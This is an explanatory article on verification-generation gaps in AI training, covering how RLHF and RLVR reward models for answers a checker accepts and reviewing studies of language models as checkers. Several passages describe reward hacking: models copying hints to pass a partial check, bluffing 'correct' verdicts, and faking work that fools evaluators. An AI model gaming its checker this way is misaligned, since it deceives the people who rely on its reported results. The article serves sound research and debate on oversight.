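# Verification-generation gaps: when seeming correct is cheaper than being correct

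## The costs of solving, faking and checking a task

The verification-generation gap is the difference between the effort needed to check an answer and the effort needed to produce a correct one. The gap is wide for a crossword, which can take an evening to fill in and a minute to compare with the printed solution. For other tasks it shrinks or reverses. Most of the current interest in it comes from work on large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly by having a program or a person judge their answers, then making answers like the approved ones more common. Where judging takes little effort, developers can supply millions of verdicts. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, and a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to give them.

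The *solving cost* of a task is the effort needed to produce a correct answer. The *faking cost* is the effort needed to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The *checking cost* is the effort needed to find out whether an answer is correct. The checker is whatever decides the reward, which may be a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof), a suite of tests, a second model or a person. Many papers call it a verifier.

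The effort needed to solve, fake or check a task depends on who does the work. A computer solves an ordinary Sudoku in a fraction of a second, while a person may need half an hour. For a language model, which can try the same question many times, effort can be measured by the number of attempts. If one in twenty of its answers is correct, it needs twenty attempts on average to produce a correct one. If one in four is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, it needs four attempts on average to produce a successful fake.

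Discussions of "easy to verify" tasks often confuse two ratios. The checking ratio is the checking cost divided by the solving cost, and it is low where the verification-generation gap is wide. The faking ratio is the faking cost divided by the solving cost, and it is below one when getting a fake accepted costs less than solving the task. Most research concerns the checking ratio. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of models that write lists of acceptable answers, describes "verifying is easier than generating" as a working premise of current training methods. It notes that the studies behind this premise compare producing a solution with judging one against a given standard. That comparison does not include attempts to get a wrong answer accepted.

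### Four tasks

A finished Sudoku is correct if it keeps the printed clues and if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits one to nine. A checker that tests all of this accepts only the solution, so no fake can pass. Suppose instead that the checker tests only the clues and the rows. Faking becomes easy, because anyone can pass by writing each row's missing digits in any order, but solving the puzzle is as hard as before and a proper check still takes a minute.

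Test suites for code raise the same problem, though less obviously. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, tested only on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, which must return 0, 1 and 55. A function that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for everything else passes all three tests and is wrong on every other input. Faking saves little effort here because a correct function is about as short. The faking ratio drops when the function is harder to write but the suite stays small. A payroll tax program may take days to write, while storing three answers takes minutes once the author knows, or stumbles on, the inputs in the suite.

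Running three tests takes well under a second, but finding out whether the payroll program is correct takes hours of reading and further testing. Those hours are the checking cost. A checker that takes much less time must be skipping part of the check, unless somebody did that part in advance, for instance by preparing an answer key. A wrong answer can pass if its errors are in the part the checker skips.

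Most readers can't fully check a long advisory essay, such as one on whether a town should close one of its two hospitals. Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. He cites Brandolini's law, a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, which holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. A reader with ten minutes can judge whether the essay is fluent, well organised and sensible-sounding, but a writer can achieve all of that without having looked at the hospitals' figures.

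No one can check a ten-year forecast until the ten years have passed. Wei's closest example is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. Anyone scoring a forecast today can judge only its reasoning, so a forecaster can fake a good forecast with persuasive reasoning alone.

The figures below are guesses at how long a skilled person would take, and nobody has measured them. They illustrate how the times for solving, faking and checking a task can compare.

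| Task and checker | Solving cost | Checking cost | Time the checker takes | Faking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, every rule tested | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | no fake exists |
| Payroll function, three tests | 10 hours | 4 hours | 1 second | 15 minutes |
| Advisory essay, a ten-minute reader | 40 hours | 60 hours | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Ten-year forecast, a reader today | 20 hours | a ten-year wait | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

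On these numbers the payroll function has a checking ratio of 0.4 and a faking ratio of 0.025. Anyone who mistook the suite's one-second run for the work of checking would class the function with the Sudoku as trivial to check, although a fake takes a fortieth of the work of a real solution. A task can also be laborious to check but hard to fake. Wei's example of a task with no verification gap is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking a total takes as much work as computing it. The checking ratio is close to one, yet a checker that redoes the sum accepts no wrong total. Wei holds that more verifiable tasks are easier to train on, and lists a fast verdict and a verdict that tracks quality closely as separate conditions. The faking ratio depends far more on how closely the verdict tracks quality than on its speed.

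### Certificates and the class NP

People on both sides of the argument about checking and solving appeal to NP, a class of problems from the theory of computation. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence such as a filled-in grid, that a computer can check in a number of steps below some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch within such a limit. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same. *The P versus NP Problem* (Stephen Cook, 2022) states the question formally.

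*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be used to generate answers by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the gap between verifying and generating is the work of searching through the candidates. Factoring is an extreme case. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook describes multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. A computer can confirm the right pair in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible.

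The definition has limits that matter for the tasks above. It guarantees a certificate only for "yes" answers. John D. Cook points out that showing that a problem has no solution is typically harder than exhibiting one, because it is hard to know when you have searched long enough, although some problems do allow a certificate that no solution exists. The definition also assumes a checker that never errs, so no fake can pass when a task has a low checking ratio in the sense of NP, whereas an essay reader or a suite of three tests may accept one.

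### How verdicts become behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by making the answers that earned more reward more likely. This changes the model's policy, its learned rule for choosing answers. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows.

1. The model answers the same question several times. Its answers differ because it picks each word partly at random. In the training of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the number was 16 answers per question.
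2. The checker gives each answer a score, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.
5. The cycle repeats over many questions, and returns to the same ones.

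Lambert explains that the change in the parameters θ from one answer y to a question x is proportional to (r − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x), where r is the answer's score, r̄ is the group's average score, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which θ must move to make y more likely. Suppose a passing answer scores 1, a failing answer scores 0, and two answers out of eight pass. The average is 0.25, so r − r̄ is +0.75 for each passing answer and −0.25 for each failing one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the question doesn't change the parameters. An answer that is never sampled cannot be reinforced directly, however good it is.

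Two families of training differ in where their scores come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. People then pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give an even chance and a one-point lead gives about 73%. RL then raises the policy's average score, with a penalty for drifting too far from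 the starting model.

According to the survey, people are asked to compare answers because they often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, which is an example of the verification-generation gap. But comparing is not the same as checking, since someone can prefer one of two essays on the town's hospitals without finding out whether either is right.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a program check each answer instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote, introduced the name. It keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of the primes below 20, and the program extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs the tests.

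According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RLVR removes the errors of the reward model and can fail only when incorrect answers pass verification, for example because test cases are weak. In practice, checkers also reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had marked wrong were right. Such a checker may reject 12/36 when it expects 1/3. The paper also cites evidence that language models used as checkers passed 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase promising to solve the problem step by step, which takes a model almost no computation to produce. RLVR therefore replaces the reward model with a checker that is often more accurate but can still be wrong, as when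 a test suite has gaps.

### Accepted errors

An accepted error is a wrong answer that the checker passes. The training update depends on an answer's score, not its correctness, so it weights a correct answer and an accepted error with the same score equally. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work this out for the whole policy in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If the checker passes every correct answer, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error, and training raises this sum regardless of the split. A policy that gives 60% correct answers and 10% accepted errors gets the same average reward as one that gives 10% correct answers and 60% accepted errors.

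Even when every accepted answer gets the same push, training can reinforce faking more than solving. In another illustrative group of eight, one answer is correct, three are accepted errors and four are rejected. The average score is 0.5, so each accepted answer gets a push of +0.5, and the accepted errors together receive three times the push of the correct answer. Moya and colleagues find the same in their general analysis, where accepted errors affect the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. The faking ratio therefore matters in training, because a fake that is easy for the model to produce appears often in its samples and is reinforced often.

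An experiment by Moya and colleagues on a small language model shows how far reward and correctness can separate. The model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits of the result. Every prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before RL, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts and 40% wrong answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% of them were correct. The researchers had designed the task to make copying easy and had taught the model to copy, so these results don't estimate how often ordinary training goes this way. They do show how a model can get stuck.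 Once nearly every answer passes, the answers within nearly every group that GRPO compares have equal scores, so the reward can do almost nothing to move the model back towards correct answers.

Raising the trained reward without doing the intended task in this way is called reward hacking, and some tasks always allow it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that must judge whether a program is correct. A test can prove that the program has a bug, but no number of passed tests proves that it has none, so a model rewarded for the verdict "correct" also gets that reward on every faulty program whose bug the tests miss. The model can instead look for an input on which the program fails, but this takes skill and earns nothing if the attempt goes wrong. Some training runs ended with a model that looked for bugs, and others with a model that bluffed with a "correct"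 that the checker could not distinguish from an honest one. The outcome depended on which side of a threshold the run fell, and that threshold depends on the reward for each answer and how often the attempts succeed.

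## The view that checking is easier than doing

Training on verdicts requires someone to judge a model's work, and people find this more difficult as the work gets harder. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike said he expected RLHF to start failing once models take on tasks that people can't reliably evaluate. He was then leading OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He proposed letting AI systems help with the evaluation, because he thinks that in many fields evaluating work is easier than producing it.

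His main example is a model that writes an entire code base. A human reviewer would probably miss subtle bugs in it, as reviewers of human code do. A second model could report a suspected bug, name the line and supply an input on which the program goes wrong. That input is a certificate that the program is faulty, and the reviewer can look at the line and run the input with far less work than it would take to find the bug.

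Leike sees the same pattern outside computing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level. He argues that otherwise there would be no professional athletes, because "nobody would know if they're actually good". Likewise, buyers can work out which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. Both are somewhat easy cases, since the score shows who won and buyers are the authority on their own preferences. Buyers would find it harder to judge whether a phone's battery will last five years.

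He accepts that the principle has exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is easier than breaking the code. He cares about whether the exceptions include the work people want from AI, and he claims that academic research, including alignment research, is not an exception. If he is right, people could hand alignment research to models and still judge the results.

Leike acknowledges that the weak point is the model that reports the flaws. People can confirm each bug it reports, but the reports don't show whether it missed others. He describes a process in which people train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to judge harder tasks, and train the next assistant on those. At each step someone has to know whether the assistant is trustworthy, which he calls an open problem. He also worries that a model might learn to recognise the tasks that nobody can judge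 and misbehave on them.

### Sending work back

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argues from the everyday experience of delegating work. John Wentworth had pointed out that writing a program that eventually stops can be easier than deciding whether a given program stops. Christiano replied that such difficulties arise in borderline cases. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall, the supplier can deliver twelve inches, which nobody needs to measure. If the pile is barely above six inches, settling the matter would take precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a client who orders a program that stops can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop.

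This makes the checker's job much smaller, because it only has to recognise some answers that are clearly correct and can reject the rest, including correct answers that are hard to confirm. The approach works well when the solver can produce clear answers with little extra effort. It works less well for the essay on the town's two hospitals, where a strict reader might reject every essay and a lenient one would reward essays that only look right.

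A supplier might also make bad work look clearly good. Christiano's example is software security, where an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere and the defender has to inspect all of the code. He grants that this makes it very hard to judge whether code is secure. But he argues that a correct claim about a particular flaw is usually easy to confirm, and that AI systems could make such claims. To change his mind, a critic would have to produce software with a vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone points it out.

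Both arguments therefore depend on somebody finding the flaw. If the searcher is less capable than whoever introduced the flaw, or has a reason to keep quiet, nobody reports it and the buyer accepts the work. How often models find the flaws in difficult work has to be measured.

### Why a checker need not be able to solve

Some reasons to expect a gap are also theoretical. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a chain of reasoning as a route from a starting point to a conclusion. A solver has to find a whole route whose steps fit together, while a checker only has to test whether each step of a given route is valid. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, in which recalling a name is harder than picking it from a list. It also describes an aesthetic gap, in which a model prefers a stronger model's writing to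 its own but can't match it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues informally that the gap is wider in creative work, because the result must be both good and new. But judging novelty requires knowing what already exists, so that part of the check may take a lot of work.

One might still suspect that a model can't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to produce the right ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it can. They study implicit reward models. Training moves the probability π(y | x) that a language model gives to an answer away from its initial value π_ref(y | x), and an implicit reward model takes its score from that change:

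r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here β is a positive constant, and an answer gets a positive score if it has become more likely. The same probabilities determine what the model writes, so the model is both checker and solver. We would therefore expect learning to check to require learning to solve in this case, if it ever does.

Razin and colleagues call such a model a verifier if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one. They prove that a model can be a verifier even if its chance of giving a correct answer is at most e^(δ/β) times the initial chance. To see why, take the initial model, multiply the probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β), and then scale all the probabilities down by the same factor so they sum to one. Every correct answer now scores exactly δ higher than every wrong one, and the correct answers are at most e^(δ/β) times as likely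 as before. With β = 1 and δ = 2.3, that factor is about 10. A model that used to find a correct answer once in a billion attempts now finds one about once in a hundred million, so it almost never solves the task even though it scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip means confirming that each point connects to the next, while finding one is a hard search problem unless P = NP. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of trips, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, the model scored the valid trip higher in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to write trips itself, it never produced a valid one, even for networks it had trained on.

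The theorem shows that such a checker can exist, and the experiment shows that training can find one for a simple task. But we can't learn much about faking from either. The theorem is about a checker that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so fakes can't fool it. In the experiment, the wrong trips came from a prepared data set, and no solver was searching for wrong trips that the model would score highly.

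### Checking competition proofs

The evidence is less clear for harder tasks. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote step-by-step proofs. Expert annotators marked each step, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error. Of the 1,860 steps in 200 proofs, 1,080 were correct.

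Each model also judged its own proofs. For each proof, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share it judged the same way as the annotators. Agreement was higher than the solve rate on all but a few problems. The researchers take this as a sign that checking tends to be easier, and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the solver.

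But the comparison favours checking from the start, because a checker chooses between only two verdicts. Guessing at random would agree with the annotators on about half of the steps, but it would not produce half a proof. On any proof with fewer than half of its steps correct, a checker who guessed would on average score above the solve rate.

Correct steps are also in the majority, which raises the agreement of any checker that tends to approve. A checker that approves everything agrees on exactly the correct steps, so its agreement equals the solve rate, 58% over the whole set. To do better, a checker must reject more wrong steps than correct ones, but it can still miss most of the errors. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, caught 110 of the 780 wrong steps and rejected 19 correct ones. Its agreement was 63%, although it approved 86% of the wrong steps.

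The same data yield a faking ratio, measured here in attempts. Pandit and colleagues count a proof as correct only if every step is correct, and their published rates imply that 42 of the 200 proofs were, or about one in every five attempts. The number of attempts per accepted error depends on how many of the other 158 proofs the checker accepted. The table is calculated from the published rates, with each checker judging all 200 proofs. gpt-oss-120B is a model whose parameters OpenAI has made public.

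| Checker | Agreement on steps | Wrong steps caught | Faulty proofs accepted (of 158) | Faking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 79% | 10 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 79% | 15 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 81% | 62% | 32 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 44% | 65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 14% | 126 | 0.33 |
| Approving everything | 58% | 0% | 158 | 0.27 |

All five models agreed with the annotators on more than 58% of the steps. Yet with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the checker, an accepted error took fewer attempts than a correct proof. The number of attempts per accepted error is an upper limit on how many it takes to fool the checker, because the models that wrote the proofs were trying to solve the problems. A model trying to fool the checker could do at least as well by making the same attempts.

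The results also bear on Leike's example of the reported bug. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the faulty proofs. When the researchers asked it for the first wrong step, it gave the right one in only 63% of these proofs, and in the rest it named another step or found no error. Weaker checkers missed gaps that a careful reader would notice. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result but proved it for only a single input, and a smaller model checking the proof approved the step.

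The annotators, most of whom had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, took an average of 90 minutes to mark each of these proofs and 63 minutes to review it, even with the official solution to hand. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have about 90 minutes per problem. Many of them fail, so the time spent per correct solution is higher, but the ratio of solving time to checking time is still far lower than for a Sudoku.

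gpt-oss-120B also checked better when it put more effort into reasoning. Its balanced score, which penalises a checker that is good only at approving or only at rejecting, rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among many quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues found that models better at solving hard mathematics tended to be better checkers. They suspect that a checker needs some baseline ability to solve problems, which the Hamiltonian-cycle model did not need for its much simpler check.

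### How much a check adds on other tasks

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure that gives no credit for approving everything. Imagine that a solver keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. In the long run, the share of accepted answers that are correct is the checker's precision. The verifier gain is this precision minus the solver's accuracy without a checker. Let s be the solver's accuracy, a the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

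precision = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·f)

If the solver is right half the time (s = 0.5) and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), the precision is 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points. A checker that accepts everything (a = f = 1) has precision s, so its gain is zero.

Lu and colleagues ran 21 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and better solvers gained no more than weaker ones. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family. The more closely a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

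The researchers suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check as they solve. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If strong models do check as they solve, their accuracy as solvers already includes some of the benefit of checking.

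Mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles brought larger gains than tests of knowledge. Lu and colleagues argue that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. The test format may also contribute, because the knowledge tests were designed as multiple choice. The solver already picks from a list, which leaves little room for a gap between recalling an answer and recognising it. The puzzles also took little searching to solve, since the Sudokus had 12 empty cells and the logic puzzles had at most eight true-or-false variables, or 256 combinations.

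Checking the product of two large matrices can take much less arithmetic than recomputing it, although Lu and colleagues also list matrix multiplication among the tasks that have no shortcut for checking. To test whether AB = C, one can compare A(Bv) with Cv for a few random vectors v, which makes a missed error unlikely. This would save little on the 4×4 matrices in their test.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and checkers on more than 4,400 problems. They found that models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, rather than following the proposed solution step by step as the theoretical argument assumes. In a sample from the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in its own solution. Checking this way saves little work and tends to fail where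 solving fails. On a question with three options, a checker that always arrives at a wrong option rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, which is worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues did see below-chance scores on hard reasoning questions.

Still, checking saved effort in some pairings. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the small model Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points lower after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. In one case study, a weak solver with a strong checker matched a strong solver working alone and used fewer tokens (the word fragments developers count to measure a model's work). The benefit shrank on the hardest problems. On the hardest mathematics problems, the checkers' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for models that were better at solving.

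### Honest mistakes and answers optimised to pass

The researchers in these three studies had not trained the solvers to get past the checkers under test. Pandit and colleagues deliberately used only errors that models had made on their own. The measurements therefore describe how well checkers catch failed attempts at solving, which is easier than catching wrong answers from solvers trained to pass the check.

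Better solvers made fewer errors, but even their honest mistakes were harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the checker, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The trend also held when two reasoning models did the checking. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, while stronger ones may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the answer reads well.

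*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) distinguishes a checker whose verdicts track the truth from one whose verdicts still do so when a solver optimises against them. The paper simulates the milder case, in which a checker picks the answer it rates highest from N candidates. If its ratings correlate with true quality at ρ, the expected gain is ρ times the gain from a perfect checker. With ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the simulated checker achieved 50.2% of the perfect gain. More candidates kept helping because the checker's errors were random. Training a solver against a fixed checker can be worse. The paper cites 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a learned reward model's score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

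A task that is much easier to check than to do can still be easier to fake than to do, and a wider verification-generation gap can even make faking relatively easier. Suppose a checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred on every task. If one answer in ten is correct, it takes 10 attempts on average to get a correct answer and about 110 to get an accepted error, which gives a faking ratio of 11. If the task is just as easy to check but only one answer in a million is correct, a correct answer takes a million attempts and an accepted error about 100, a ratio of 0.0001. With 16 answers per question, as for DeepSeek-R1, about 15% of groups would contain an accepted error and one in 62,500 would contain a correct answer. Training would therefore reinforce thousands of wrong answers before it reached the first correct one.

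## The view that checking is not easier in general

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the examples behind the optimistic view are biased toward tasks that are easy to check. Leike points out that a client can confirm a reported bug with little work, and Christiano's customer can see that a pile of sand is tall, but both tasks were easy to check to begin with. Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the general claim that checking is easier back to the complexity class NP.

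Testing a password takes a moment, while guessing it can take years. People who study P and NP meet many problems like this, and most believe that the two classes differ. But NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Wentworth concludes that the theory supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

Christiano replied that the intuition comes from ordinary work, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth saw the same bias in these examples, because people tend to outsource work whose quality they can judge. He added that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered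 that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

Whether a meaningful chance of being caught is enough to deter faking depends on the penalty. A fraudster risks prison, which is far worse than living on an honest income. In the training described earlier, a rejected fake scores 0, the same as an honest attempt that fails. Suppose a model solves a task once in ten attempts, and the checker catches 70% of its fakes. Faking scores 0.3 on average and honest work scores 0.1, so training reinforces faking even though the checker catches most fakes.

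### Programs that stop

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine this for every program.

1. Suppose that a program H always answers correctly.
2. Write a second program, D, that asks H whether D itself will stop and then does the opposite. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
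3. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Several readers objected that Wentworth compares writing one program with judging all of them. The writer can pick a program that obviously stops, such as one with no loops or calls to itself, and a checker can confirm that it stops just as quickly. One reader extended the point to any simple method of producing answers, since a checker who knows the method can run it and see whether it produces the submitted answer. This fails when the method makes random choices, because the checker might have to try every possible choice.

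Another reader offered a cleaner example, the semiprime, which is the product of two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication. Someone who receives only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it. John D. Cook used factoring to show how much harder solving can be than checking. Checking a semiprime becomes easy if the producer also supplies the two primes, because the checker can test that both are prime and multiply them.

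The certificate reply to the halting argument is that it leaves out the evidence a checker would normally get. For problems in NP, the checker tests evidence supplied with the answer, but Wentworth's program writer supplies none. People who write a program that stops usually know why it stops. A program that counts down from a million, for example, stops because its counter falls by one on each pass through the loop and the loop ends at zero. The checker can demand that reason and reject any program whose reason is too hard to follow. Christiano's example of a program to reject is one that searches the standard axioms of arithmetic for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. To predict whether it stops, the checker would have to know whether those axioms are consistent.

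Another reply is that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question need never be harder than solving it, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer alone. This doesn't show that checking is easier, however, and it assumes that the checker can solve the problem. The argument is also less useful when a task has many correct answers. A client who has written her own payroll program can compare its results with those of a contractor's program on sample inputs, but she can't tell from this whether the contractor's program is right on all other inputs.

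### Producers who work against the checker

Wentworth answers these replies by arguing that the checker doesn't choose what she is given to check. He thinks checking is likely to be harder than producing when the producer is an adversary, perhaps only implicitly, because the check then has to work on every input the producer might pick. Sending back unclear work does not solve this, because a producer searching for something that will pass will look for work that deceives both the client and her checking procedure, and she will see no reason to send it back.

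In a 2022 exchange with Christiano, he turned this into a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a human evaluator like good plans for aligning AI, and only some of those really are good. Being good is a complicated extra condition, and in a space this large every such condition rules out nearly all the remaining documents. The documents that only look good must then vastly outnumber those that also are good. If the ratio were a billion to one, a search that stopped at the first document the evaluator approved would almost certainly stop at a bad one.

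Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors, yet people who try to write good plans do not produce a persuasive bad one nearly every time. He also found it implausible that the argument gives the same answer for poor and excellent evaluators until they are almost perfect, since whether people can delegate alignment work should depend on how well they can evaluate claims about it. Wentworth agreed that human authors differ from a blind search, but he attributed the difference to their ability to examine the reasoning behind their plan and trust the process as well as the result. A whole process of thought is harder for a person to fake than a finished document, but he doubts that this protects anyone from an AI that thinks very differently from us.

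The count describes a search guided only by the evaluator's verdict. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned from human writing, so its first attempts are far from random documents, and how often it fakes at the start depends on what it learned before. But training still reinforces attempts based on the evaluator's verdict. Christiano estimated that deceiving an evaluator is obviously easier when the evaluation is short. With a long evaluation and well-informed critics looking for holes, he expected good work to become easier than deception quickly, at a speed that depends on the kind of work, but neither of them had measurements.

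### Fridges, desks and outsourced code

Wentworth's practical examples come mostly from *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 post about why he and Christiano disagree. He claims that if he picks an object in his house at random and researches it in depth, it usually turns out to be worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix a defect that doesn't affect sales. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows indoor air out of the house and so draws warm air in from outside.

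A desk can have a hidden defect even though its owner uses it every day. Wentworth describes sitting at a screen in a position that bends his neck. He adjusts without noticing, and by the time his neck hurts, the cause is no longer obvious. Someone buying a chair can easily confirm that it holds her weight and has no sharp edges, but a few minutes in a shop won't show what sitting in it eight hours a day will do to her back. Wentworth suspects that the engineers often know which compromises they made, in which case the defects are hidden only from the buyer.

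The evidence for the claim about household goods is thin. One reader who had once researched pens agreed with it. Another found that reading up on popular products mostly revealed clever features that he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth says the claim is testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many products in depth. When a reader complained that the post gave too little evidence for such a strong claim, Wentworth replied that its purpose had not been to convince people.

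Outsourced software is a stronger example because the client's questions are definite. A contractor delivers a large amount of code in C, a language in which small mistakes often create security holes, and the client wants to know whether the code does what she asked and whether an attacker can break it. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets a written specification, seems able to answer both questions. Wentworth replies that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that many clients couldn't write it because they don't know precisely what they want. He would also expect a security specialist to distrust the proof's assumptions.

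He overstates this for some programs. The specification of a sorting routine fits in one line, since it only has to say that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Writing a fast routine takes much longer. His claim is more convincing for the payroll program, because a full specification would have to state the tax rules for every kind of employee, and working those out is most of the programmer's job.

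For some tasks, nobody knows how to check the work. Wentworth imagines receiving a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He could follow every step and still not know whether the premises describe those values correctly. In another example, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty, and the company gets only one launch. After the product fails, the worker who made one of the connectors still can't tell whether he did his job properly unless somebody pays for a long investigation.

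Wentworth presents these as problems outside NP, and one commenter objected to the label. Complexity classes sort precisely stated questions by the computation they need, and choosing a fridge by one's values isn't a precisely stated question. More computing power wouldn't help, because nobody can say what to compute. The objection is right about the theory, but the choice of fridge is still just as hard to check. The objection also applies to arguments from NP that advice or research must be easier to judge than to produce.

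### Easier than doing it, but not easy

Another reply to Wentworth is that his opponents claim only that checking a fridge is easier than making one, which can be true even if checking it is difficult. A hidden defect would count against them only if building a better fridge took less effort than noticing the defect.

This reply is correct about the checking ratio. A buyer who spent 20 hours researching fridges might find most of the defects, while designing and building one would take her thousands of hours. But she will probably spend one hour, and the manufacturer only has to hide the defects she could find in that time. A fridge with well-hidden defects costs less to make than a good one and sells just as well, so faking a good fridge is easier than making one, even though checking a fridge is also easier than making one. Much of the dispute about household goods comes from confusing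 these two comparisons, because Wentworth's examples are about faking and the replies defend the claim about checking.

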